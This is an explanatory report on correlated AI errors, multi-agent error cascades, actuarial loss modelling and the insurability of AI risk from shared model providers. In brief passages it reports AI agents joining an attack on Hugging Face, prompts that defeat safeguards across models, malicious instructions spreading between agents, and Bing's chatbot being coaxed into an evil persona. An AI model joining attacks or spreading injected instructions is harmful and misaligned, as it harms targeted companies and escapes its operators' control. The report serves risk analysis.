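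The measure of amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other features of the groups, such as their efficiency. The kind of task mattered much more. In a planning game in which each step depends on the last, agents working separately failed 83% of the time, compared with 43% for a single agent. In financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, a group with a central agent failed 37% of the time, compared with 65% for a single agent.

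Errors can also shrink as they pass from agent to agent. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which language models revised one another's answers in sequence. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later models may have removed doubtful claims but introduced a few mistakes.

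An error's effect may depend on whether all the agents receive it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in questions that groups of agents had to answer, using three models and six ways of organising the work. When one agent received the error, the rest of the group usually corrected or ignored it, and average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When every agent that read the shared question received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

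None of these experiments measures R in a deployed system. A chain of three agents is too short to show whether errors would keep spreading through a thousand, and planted errors show how a group reacts to an error rather than how often it makes one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread and finds that a single error can quickly reach many agents when an indicator similar to R exceeds 1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, although these numbers alone cannot show how far the agents influenced one another.

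### Faults that grow before anyone finds them

Some faults do more damage the longer they last. A wrong figure in a database may enter reports, which other people and systems then copy. If the number of errors starts at one and grows exponentially at rate g, it reaches e^(gt) after time t. Suppose someone finds and stops the fault at a constant rate δ per day. The probability that it lasts longer than t is then e^(−δt).

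The fault reaches a size x after a time of ln x ÷ g. It therefore grows beyond x with probability

P(X > x) = e^(−δ ln x ÷ g) = x^(−δ/g).

This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of δ ÷ g. William Reed and Barry Hughes described the general result in 2002 to explain why power laws are so common. The final size has a heavy tail even though the growth and the time to discovery do not, because a fault that lasts a few times longer than average can be thousands of times as large.

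If discovery takes 10 days on average, δ is 0.1. The next table shows how the outcome depends on the growth rate, with continuous compounding. In the last column, a scheduled audit finds every remaining fault on day 30.

| Daily growth | Tail index | Chance of more than 100 errors | Average errors | Average errors with audit on day 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2 | 0.01% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8% | 1.25 | 0.3% | 5 | 2.8 |
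| 10% | 1 | 1% | infinite | 4 |
| 15% | 0.67 | 4.6% | infinite | 11.4 |

The columns for tail index, chance of more than 100 errors and average errors assume no audit. With the audit, a fault that grows by 15% a day can reach at most about 90 errors.

The average time to discovery is a poor guide to the average damage. At 10% growth, a fault that is always found after exactly 10 days would reach 2.7 errors. If discovery takes 10 days only on average, the mean number of errors is infinite, and all the difference comes from faults that last much longer. An operator may therefore gain more from guaranteeing that every fault is found within a month than from finding typical faults a little faster.

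Growth in output volume has the same effect even if errors never spread. If a fault spoils a fixed share of outputs and use of the product grows at a rate g, the total number of wrong outputs before discovery is proportional to (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g, where T is the time to discovery. The tail index of this total is again δ ÷ g. A product that grows by 1% a day has an index of 10, so very large totals are extremely rare. During a launch in which use grows by 10% a day, the index is 1, which implies an infinite average. The actual average is finite because no product can grow that fast for long; a year of such growth would multiply use about 7 × 10¹⁵ times. But the formula can hold for the first few weeks, when the operator also has the least experience of the system's faults.

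### When more use reduces errors

The Pareto result assumes that a large fault is no easier to find than a small one. In practice, more errors usually mean more complaints. Suppose that each error adds h to the daily chance of discovery, so that a fault of size x has a discovery rate of δ + hx. The probability that it grows beyond x becomes

P(X > x) = x^(−δ/g) × e^(−h(x − 1)/g).

The exponential factor removes the heavy tail. With 10% growth, δ = 0.1 and h = 0.001, the average number of errors falls from infinity to about 5, and the chance of more than 1,000 errors falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 22 million. Even a weak link between errors and complaints can therefore prevent the largest losses, provided that staff have time to read the complaints. If the same staff also review outputs, a surge in volume can slow discovery when the fault is growing fastest.

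Higher volume also shortens the time to the first complaint. Suppose a fault makes 0.1% of outputs wrong, users report one wrong output in 50, and a repair takes one day after the first report. At 10,000 outputs a day, the first report arrives after about five days and 50 errors, and 10 more errors occur during the repair. At a million outputs a day, the first report also arrives after about 50 errors, but within only 72 minutes, and another 1,000 errors occur during the repair.

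When volume increases a hundredfold, the total rises from 60 errors per fault to 1,050, so errors per output fall by more than 80%. An operator who assumed a constant error rate would have expected 6,000. Most of the larger service's errors occur during the repair. If a repair took one hour instead of a day, the larger service would have about 92 errors per fault and the smaller one about 50.

One repair can protect every later output, because all copies of a model or prompt change together. If a fault makes a share q of outputs wrong, and the operator notices the first error and repairs the fault perfectly, the chance that the fault remains after n outputs is (1 − q)^n. The fault therefore adds q(1 − q)^n to the expected error rate. This is never more than about 0.37 ÷ n for any q, because the operator has almost certainly repaired a common fault by then, and a rare one causes few errors.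 For a system that started with 100 separate faults, the expected error rate would be at most 37 per million outputs after the first million, and at most 3.7 per million after the first ten million.

Real repairs are less reliable. An operator may fix the harm caused by one wording of a prompt but miss another wording, and each update can introduce new faults. In one experiment by Yu, Lu and colleagues, however, a single repair restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Disabling some agents' instructions cut accuracy from 32% to about 17%, and restoring the instructions of the one agent their model picked out raised it to 31%.

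Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among real queries as use grows. Operators can then forecast how much longer the system can run before a failure becomes likely, and update the forecast with each day's data. This would also reduce the problem of test queries that differ from real ones, although it requires repeated sampling or access to the model's probabilities. Operators can also look for faults in the early stages of a release, while volume is still low.

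All of these benefits depend on someone noticing the error. A wrong answer about tax may do no visible harm until the user files a return months later. If the first complaint arrives 30 days after the first wrong answer, a system that produces a million outputs a day with an error rate of 0.1% will have given 30,000 wrong answers by then, compared with 300 for a system with the same error rate and a hundredth of the volume.

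## Estimating dependence from little data

An operator may know fairly well how much volume, error rate and damage per error each vary, but have too few bad days on record to tell how they vary together. Even then, the separate distributions limit how much the expected loss can differ from the result of the product formula.

### Bounds under unknown dependence

If N, p and L each follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the expected loss lies between 0.22 and 20 times the product of their averages. These limits hold for every form of dependence and are the same as those for lognormal factors that all share one correlation.

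To derive them, let m be the sum of the averages of ln N, ln p and ln L. Each factor's average is exp(1/2) times its median, so the product of the three averages is exp(m + 3/2).

The expected loss is highest when the factors rise together, so that the busiest day also has the highest error rate and the costliest errors, and so on down the ranking. Swapping the error rates of two days would pair the higher rate with the smaller N × L and lower the total. When the factors rise together, the logarithm of each factor equals its average plus the same standard normal variable Z, so the daily loss is exp(m + 3Z), where m is the sum of the three average logarithms. The average daily loss is then exp(m + 9/2), which is exp(3), or about 20, times the product of the factors' averages.

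Dependence cannot change the average of ln(NpL), which is always m. By Jensen's inequality, the average of NpL is therefore at least exp(m), which is exp(−3/2) ≈ 0.22 times the product of the averages. The expected loss reaches this lower limit if the other two factors exactly offset any change in one, so that N × p × L is the same every day. This happens if every pair of the three normally distributed logarithms has a correlation of −0.5, because their deviations from their averages then always add up to zero.

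A product-formula estimate of $10,000 a day is therefore compatible with a range of about $2,200 to $201,000. If the standard deviations are 0.5 instead of 1, the range narrows to about $6,900 to $21,200.

Past losses may not rule out the upper end of the range. When error rate, output volume and loss severity rise together, about one day in 740 accounts for half of the expected loss, and a year of records has a 61% chance of containing no such day.

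*Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) describes a way to use partial knowledge of the dependence. The analyst separates the observations where they trust the fitted dependence from those where they don't, and calculates bounds that allow any dependence in the second group. This can narrow the range, but not by much if the second group contains the worst days. Suppose the operator knows that the three factors are independent on 99% of days, but each factor's highest 1% of values may fall on the same days. The expected loss could still be nearly 16 times the result of the product formula.

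Measuring one link properly can help more. If the operator finds that N and p are independent, N × p is lognormal with a log standard deviation of √2, and only its link with L remains unknown. The range is then exp(−√2) to exp(√2), or 0.24 to 4.1 times the product formula. The operator can test for independence using daily counts of outputs and errors, without any loss data.

Value at risk is harder to bound than an average. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) gives a numerical method for finding the range of a portfolio's value at risk when only the distributions of its components are known. The method works for up to several hundred components, but the range can be wide even with two. Suppose two systems each have daily losses that follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 1.5. Each system's own 1% value at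 risk is $21,500.

| How the two losses combine | 1% value at risk of the total | 1% expected shortfall of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest possible value at risk | $22,500 | $129,000 |
| Always move together | $43,100 | $129,000 |
| Highest possible value at risk | $68,400 | $129,000 |

In all three cases, both systems have their worst 1% of losses on the same days. The highest value at risk comes from pairing the largest of these losses in one system with the smallest in the other, so that the combined loss on each of those days is at least $68,400. The lowest comes from pairing them in any order and keeping combined losses on the other 99% of days as even as possible. Value at risk then doesn't reflect the shared worst days, because they lie beyond the cut-off. Expected shortfall includes them, and $129,000 is the highest expected shortfall possible for these two systems.

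With more components, an analyst needs a computer search. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Expertise* explains the usual one, the Rearrangement Algorithm. The algorithm starts from a table with a row for each simulation and a column for each kind of loss. It reorders one column at a time, placing that column's largest values beside the smallest sums of the other columns, until the row totals are as even as it can make them. The smallest total in the worst 1% is then close to the highest possible value at risk.

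Embrechts and colleagues also find that knowing the losses are positively dependent typically does not lower the upper bound by much, while knowing the joint distribution of groups of losses can lower it a lot. The same is true of the three lognormal factors. If the operator knows only that they tend to rise together, the lower limit increases from 0.22 to 1 but the upper limit stays at 20. Knowing the joint distribution of N and p lowers the upper limit to 4.1.

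### Testing when errors are correlated

Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without an error. If the tests are independent, a system with error rate p would do this with probability (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.1%.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.01, the variance formula for shared errors implies that the 3,000 tests count as about 97 independent ones (3,000 ÷ (1 + 2,999 × 0.01)). The upper bound rises to roughly 3%, thirty times the bound under independence.

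That 3% is only an approximation. The effective number of tests comes from the variance of the error count, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no errors at all, which ρ does not determine. If all 3,000 tests run on the same day and ρ is 0.01, the bound depends on how the shared errors arise:

- It is about 0.9% if the daily error rate follows a beta distribution.
- It stays at about 0.1% if the shared cause is a rare fault that spoils every output, as in the beta-factor model. But the clean test then says almost nothing about that fault.
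- It is about 16% if the system makes no errors on one day in twenty and gets 17% of outputs wrong on all the others. This pattern is contrived, but it also has a ρ of 0.01.

Spreading tests over more days helps more than adding tests on the same day. If the operator runs 100 tests a day for 30 days, and results from different days are independent, each day's tests count as about 50 independent tests and the whole set as about 1,500. By the same approximation, the upper bound falls to 0.2%. With 30,000 tests on a single day, the bound would still be about 3%. Tests that share a prompt template or source document can be correlated in the same way, so varying the templates and documents also adds information.

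An operator cannot estimate ρ, the correlation between errors, from a test that produced no errors. The operator has to estimate it from earlier versions, similar systems or errors that reviewers caught, and assume that the new version's errors are similarly correlated.

### Severity curves fitted to pooled errors

Actuaries usually fit one distribution to the number of claims and another to the size of all observed claims, and then combine the two. Blier-Wong shows that the second fit is wrong if the number and size of claims are linked. A policy with ten claims contributes ten times as many observations to the pool as a policy with one. If K is the number of claims on a policy, the pooled claims follow the distribution

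P(pooled claim ≤ x) = Σ [n × P(K = n) ÷ E[K]] × P(L ≤ x, given K = n),

where the sum runs over all n from 1 upwards. The factor n in the weight causes the bias.

Drawing costs from the pool of all logged errors, independently of the number of errors, can badly misstate the worst losses. The average total is still right because it needs only the error-weighted average cost. In the earlier example, ordinary days have 1,000 errors at $10 each, and the 5% of days that are bad have 20,000 at $50 each. Just over half of all logged errors cost $50, although no error costs that much on 95% of days. Drawing from this pool gives the correct expected loss of $59,500 a day, but the simulated bad day costs about $610,000 instead of $1 million, and the simulated ordinary day costs about $30,500 instead of $10,000.

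Blier-Wong measured the bias on simulated portfolios of 500 to 10,000 policies, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. The claims followed a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2. With an average of two claims per policy, the usual method overestimated the parameter by as much as 0.21, or about 10%. With ten claims per policy, the largest error was 0.08. Increasing the number of policies did not remove the bias.

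The usual method and Blier-Wong's correction both estimated the average total to within about 0.4% in a typical portfolio of 10,000 policies. An analyst who checks a fitted severity curve only by comparing predicted and actual average totals would therefore accept a wrong curve.

Blier-Wong's remedy is to fit the distribution that the pooled claims actually follow. The analyst writes the formula above with three sets of parameters, for the claim count, the claim size and the link between them, and chooses the values that best fit the observed counts and pooled claims. This reduced the largest bias in the shape parameter to 0.004.

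The analyst also has to treat each policy, not each claim, as one observation when calculating the standard error. With ten claims per policy, treating claims as independent made the standard error of the estimated link 28% too small, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 84% of the time. For an AI operator, one observation might be a day or a model version.

The correction depends on assuming the right form of link, and Blier-Wong tested it only on data simulated from that form. The correction also assumes that the order of claims within a policy is unrelated to their size. This assumption would fail if an operator repaired a fault after its first expensive error, because later errors would tend to be cheaper.

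### Four ways to model the links

Bounds may be too wide for setting a reserve or comparing two designs, so analysts often choose a specific model of dependence. The four main types of model require different information and fail in different ways.

| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | A fitted distribution for each factor, and how their ranks relate | Draw linked ranks and convert each to a value | The chosen copula makes joint extremes too rare |
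| Common-factor simulation | How each factor responds to a shared cause | Draw the shared cause, then the factors | It omits a cause or gives it the wrong distribution |
| Event-based model | A list of events with frequency, reach and damage | Simulate years of events and add up the losses | It treats events missing from the list as impossible |
| Expert elicitation with a Bayesian network | Experts' ranges for each factor under stated conditions | Combine the answers and simulate | The experts share the same mistakes |

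A copula describes how the ranks of several quantities relate, separately from each quantity's own distribution. Suppose an operator has fitted one distribution to the number of errors per day and another to the damage per error. The copula generates pairs of ranks, such as "higher than on 98% of days" for errors and "higher than on 95% of days" for damage. The operator then looks up the corresponding values in the two fitted distributions. The operator can therefore change the copula without refitting either distribution.

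The Gaussian copula takes its ranks from correlated normal variables. Given that one variable is extreme, the chance that the other is also extreme falls towards zero as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter, unless the correlation is perfect. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues use the Gumbel copula, in which this chance levels off at 2 − 2^(1/θ), where θ is the strength of the link. The limit is 59% at θ = 2. The next table compares this Gumbel copula with a Gaussian copula with the same overall rank correlation (Kendall's tau = 0.5).

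| Definition of an extreme day | Chance that damage per error is extreme, given an extreme number of errors: independent | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest 1% | 1% | 27% | 59% |
| Highest 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% | 59% |
| Highest 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% | 59% |

The Gaussian copula is much better than assuming independence, but it makes the most extreme joint events about a sixth as likely as the Gumbel copula does. A year of daily data can hardly distinguish the two, because the Gaussian copula predicts about one day in that year when both quantities are in their highest 1%, and the Gumbel copula predicts about two.

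Common-factor simulation models a shared cause of the dependence instead of a statistical link. For example, Nagaraj and Lee simulate attacks that change several settings at once. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues test a version for banks, in which a yearly stress level Z sets both the average number of losses, exp(a + αZ), and their scale, exp(b + βZ). They report that it did no better than assuming independence at the most extreme loss levels, and attribute this to the Gaussian copula's weakness in the tail.

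This explanation does not fit the model's equations. If α and β are positive, the expected number of losses and their scale both rise with the same Z, so their extremes always coincide. The difference may come from other parts of the full model, which generated the test data. There, stress persists from one year to the next, which nearly doubles its variance, and past losses make new ones more likely. A common-factor model can therefore correctly link the number of losses to their scale and still understate the worst losses because the shared factor varies too little.

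Event-based models, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes, do not need a correlation as an input. The analyst lists possible events and estimates how often each happens, what it reaches and how much damage it does there. For an AI system with a million outputs a day, a short list with invented figures might be:

| Event | Times a year | Wrong outputs per event | Damage per error | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
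|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty update | 2 | 20,000 | $10 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Corrupted database | 0.5 | 50,000 | $50 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Widely copied attack | 0.1 | 200,000 | $100 | $20 million | $2 million |

Volume, error rate and damage vary together because each event determines all three. The expected loss is $3.65 million a year, and the rarest event accounts for 55% of it. That event's frequency is also the hardest to estimate, since an operator would expect to see it once in ten years and insurers' loss data have large gaps. Leaving it off the list would cut the estimate by more than half, and nothing in the result would show that an event was missing.

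When there is too little historical data to estimate frequencies, analysts can ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then at several levels of AI capability. Two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, define the levels. The estimated quantities form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others.

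In a Delphi study of one of the nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the method relies on experts because historical data are scarce.

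The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more when the estimates concerned AI systems that could solve harder test problems. In the models, the AI systems of the time appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explains the increase across scenarios, so estimating only AI's effect on the number of attacks could miss much of it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

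Murray and colleagues simulate losses from each expert's answers separately and then combine the results, so the answers of an expert who is pessimistic about everything stay together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year, a 1% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, and another expects 1,000 attacks, a 10% success rate and $10 million. Their expected annual losses are $1 million and $1 billion, which average about $500 million. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives about $166 million. The difference reflects uncertainty about which expert is right, and is not evidence that attacks and damage rise together from year to year.

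Experts who read the same reports may make the same mistakes, so nine of them provide fewer than nine independent opinions. This is a particular concern for the language models, which gave narrower ranges than the human experts and often estimated smaller increases in quantities. Kohli's panel of nine models provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes, so close agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence of accuracy. Anterola and colleagues, whose cyber estimate follows the same approach, say that structured expert estimates, incident data and realistic tests should replace the values they chose themselves.

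An operator could combine these methods by using its logs for common faults, an event list for rare ones, and expert judgment for frequencies that cannot be estimated from the logs. It could then compare the result with the bounds for unknown dependence.

### Records to keep

An operator can estimate the error correlation by applying the variance formula for shared errors to daily counts of outputs and errors. In the earlier example with a million outputs a day and a correlation of 0.001, the estimate has a standard error of about 30% after 90 days if the daily error rate follows a beta distribution and days are unrelated. If each day's rate depends mostly on the model version in use, the number of versions matters more than the number of days, and 90 days might cover only three versions.

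Some recorded losses may be smaller than they would have been without a limit. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, describes this problem for AI subscriptions with usage caps. The provider can't see how much a user would have consumed beyond the cap, although the heaviest users matter most for its reserves. Statistical methods for censored data can allow for this if the provider knows which users reached the cap. Similarly, if an operator shuts down a system after $50,000 of damage, the log should list the loss as at least $50,000 and include the shutdown.

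To estimate the links between volume, error rate and damage, an operator would need to record:

- Outputs in each period, including periods without errors, with separate counts for routine and high-stakes cases.
- Errors in each period, including those that reviewers caught before they did any damage.
- The loss from each error, the dates of the error and of the loss, and whether a shutdown or a contractual limit reduced the recorded amount.
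- The model version behind each output, together with the prompt, tools and data sources in use at the time.
- The shared cause of each group of errors, with one identifier per cause, so that 10,000 errors from one faulty update also count as one event.

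## Insuring AI losses that arrive together

A company that can't rule out a very large loss can try to insure against it. An insurer can offer cheap cover if its policyholders rarely claim in the same year. But many companies now run their AI systems on the same few models, so one fault could make thousands of them claim together, a risk insurers call accumulation.

### A pool with and without a shared provider

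Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Claims average $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total exceeds $132 million only about once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose all the policyholders use the same model provider, and half of each one's risk comes from a fault at that provider. The fault occurs once in 200 years on average and causes a claim on every policy. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays about $50 million in most years and just over $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

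The insurer needs enough capital to pay those claims whenever the fault occurs. The next table adds the cost of that capital to the average claim, assuming that the insurer wants to survive all but one year in 1,000 and that investors want an extra 8% a year for risking their money. It leaves out the insurer's running costs.

| Pool of 10,000 policies | Average claims a year | Claims exceeded in one year in 1,000 | Price per policy |
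|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent claims | $100 million | $132 million | $10,300 |
| One shared provider | $100 million | $10.1 billion | $90,000 |
| Three providers with a third of the policies each | $100 million | $3.4 billion | $36,000 |
| One shared provider, its faults excluded | $50 million | $73 million | $5,200 |

Few companies would pay $90,000 a year for $1 million of cover that they expect to use once in a century.

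Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, made a similar argument to the Financial Times in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that he said insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

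A thousand claims of $400,000 cost an insurer the same as one claim of $400 million, so the number of claims is not a problem in itself. But an insurer that covers one company for $400 million knows the most it can lose, and it can pass on the risk, for instance by paying 20 reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to take $20 million each. When many policyholders share a provider, the insurer may not know how many of them would claim, and its reinsurers may already carry the same risk through other insurers. If a thousand policyholders each claimed $50 million, the total would be $50 billion.

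Reinsurers cover hurricanes, which cause thousands of claims at once, by combining them with unrelated risks, such as earthquakes on another continent. They could add AI faults to the same mix. CSIS therefore goes too far in concluding that reinsurance does not work for these faults because the pool is "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". But a reinsurer gains little by spreading its AI policies around the world, because, unlike a hurricane, which damages one region, a faulty model can affect customers in most countries and industries.

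### How one cause can reach many policies

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes six sources of accumulation:

- Changes in the law. One court ruling or statute can increase the liability of many unrelated companies. Unexpected legal changes contributed to the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.
- Cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.
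- Shared applications and tools. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.
- Model providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the business market. Withdrawing a widely used model could change many customers' risks at once, and so could releasing one with new abilities, such as Mythos Preview.
- Weaknesses common to most models, such as prompts that defeat every developer's safeguards or malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent.
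- Interactions between agents. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms that could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance. One faulty model might lead to a professional negligence claim, a data breach claim and a shareholder lawsuit against the same company. An insurer that adds up its AI exposure separately for each type of policy would miss this accumulation.

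Several things make a simultaneous failure less likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also frequently patch and rebuild much of their software, so a hidden fault has less time to cause claims than asbestos did. So far, researchers have found most of the known weaknesses before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

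A backup model protects a company better against an outage than against a wrong answer. Customers notice an outage and can switch, but they may act on a wrong answer for months. Models from different developers also often make the same mistakes, so the backup might have been wrong too. In the table, splitting the policies among three providers cuts the price by 60%, but only because the providers' faults are assumed to be independent.

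The legal risk is hard to judge. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports on a July 2026 study of 559 American federal court opinions involving AI, which found that judges had mostly applied existing law rather than created new rules. This makes a sudden change in the law look less likely, although existing law can also produce surprises. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled in a single decision that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

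### Exclusions, limits and new policies

Most insurance for AI losses is "silent", meaning it comes from general policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have not charged for this risk and often do not know how much of it they have. Many are now asking regulators for permission to exclude it.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, mostly Verisk's, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Insurers with approval can still offer cover without an exclusion. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no plans to use its exclusion yet. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, courts have not settled how broadly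 such exclusions apply.

The broadest exclusions apply to much more than losses that arrive together. W.R. Berkley's wording bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI. It would also exclude isolated errors, which insurers could easily pool. Chubb's narrower approach covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once.

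The last row of the table shows why this exclusion appeals to insurers. Excluding the provider's faults halves the average claims but cuts the price by about 94%, because the insurer no longer needs capital for a year with $10 billion in claims. Policyholders then bear those losses themselves.

Companies that lose money through a faulty AI model would probably recover little of it from the provider. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from some intellectual property claims. A company that pays $100,000 a year and loses $10 million could therefore recover at most 1% of its loss.

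*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends excluding failures of model providers for now, but warns that such exclusions may be hard to apply. If an agent gives a customer a false answer, the cause could be the model or how the policyholder set it up. Without detailed logs, the insurer and policyholder may be unable to tell which.

Insurers also limit what they pay on each policy. The new specialist policies pay up to $25 million at Armilla and up to $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. But one fault can affect many policies, so an insurer with 200 policies of $50 million each could still owe $10 billion from a single fault.

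The insurer's cost also depends on whether related claims count as one event. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer, and the operator's policy pays losses above $50,000 per event, up to $5 million. If each customer claims $20,000, the insurer pays nothing if every claim is a separate event and $5 million if they all count as one. If each customer claims $200,000, it pays $150 million for separate events (unless the policy also has an overall limit) but still only $5 million for one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI policies should state in advance which losses count as one, such as all the false answers caused by one bad dataset.

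Some insurers already sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays when a model performs below an agreed level, and CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Companies that control their own models can often get these policies most easily. For example, AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Companies that use an outside service are the most likely to share a provider's faults.

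*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers advertise cover for many individual threats, such as false answers and declining model accuracy. It describes dependence on a few model providers as the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI. The paper relies mainly on public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so it doesn't establish what insurers would pay.

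### Few claims but more incidents

Insurance claims for AI losses are still modest. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, is tracking some worth millions of euros, but AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, IT-Online reports. Allianz argues that the true exposure is larger because insurers record some AI losses under older categories, such as cyber or product liability. This is plausible, but it also means nobody can measure those losses from current claims data.

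Counts of AI incidents have risen quickly. The same Allianz report cites an MIT database that recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Stanford's AI Index, which CSIS cites, gives a lower count of 362 for 2025.

In a 2026 study, the insurance economist Martin Eling examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that he found the number of cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the count by 3.7 and the higher one by 11. Eling cautions that the figures also reflect wider use of AI, more reporting and changes in what the databases include, and that insurers shouldn't treat them as estimates of losses.

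An insurer would need to know how many incidents occur for a given amount of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, while the MIT incident count grew by 48%. Incidents per dollar of spending therefore fell by more than 60%. The comparison is crude because many incidents have nothing to do with business spending, but it shows that the count can rise while the rate falls.

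Incident counts are also a poor measure of accumulation, because a database may record a fault that harms 10,000 companies as one incident, the same as a fault that harms one. RAND found that misinformation dominates the recorded incidents, while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, for example, was a very large loss for one company, not thousands of claims from one faulty model.

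The absence of a widespread insured loss so far is weak evidence that the risk is small. If such an event had a 0.5% chance each year, the chance of five years without one would be about 98%. At 10% a year, it would still be 59%. The record makes a very high annual probability unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish 0.5% from 10%.

### The $100 billion scenario

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and companies then stopped using AI. Its precedent is the period after the 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

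This is a scenario rather than a forecast because it has no probability attached. If the event happened once every 1,000 years, the direct damage would average $100 million a year. If it happened once every 20 years, the average would be $5 billion a year. Henderson and colleagues' estimate for cyber events was of similar size but included a frequency.

The report's lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and owns a safety standard for AI agents. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that large companies hold back from using AI until someone has measured and managed the risk. Kalinich is one of the report's many co-authors, so his warning is not independent of the report's.

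The report's assessment of present risk is more cautious than its scenario suggests. It says the available evidence points to accumulation risk that is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers and give AI more important work.

### Proposals for a government backstop

If one event could cost more than private insurers can pay, a government could cover the losses above a set amount. The United States has done this for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002. CSIS proposes preparing a backstop for AI modelled on the nuclear scheme. In that scheme, each operator has its own insurance, the whole industry pays for a second layer after an accident, and the government backs both.

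*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion fund, the government would be left to cover $79.5 billion, or about 80%, of the damage in the report's $100 billion scenario.

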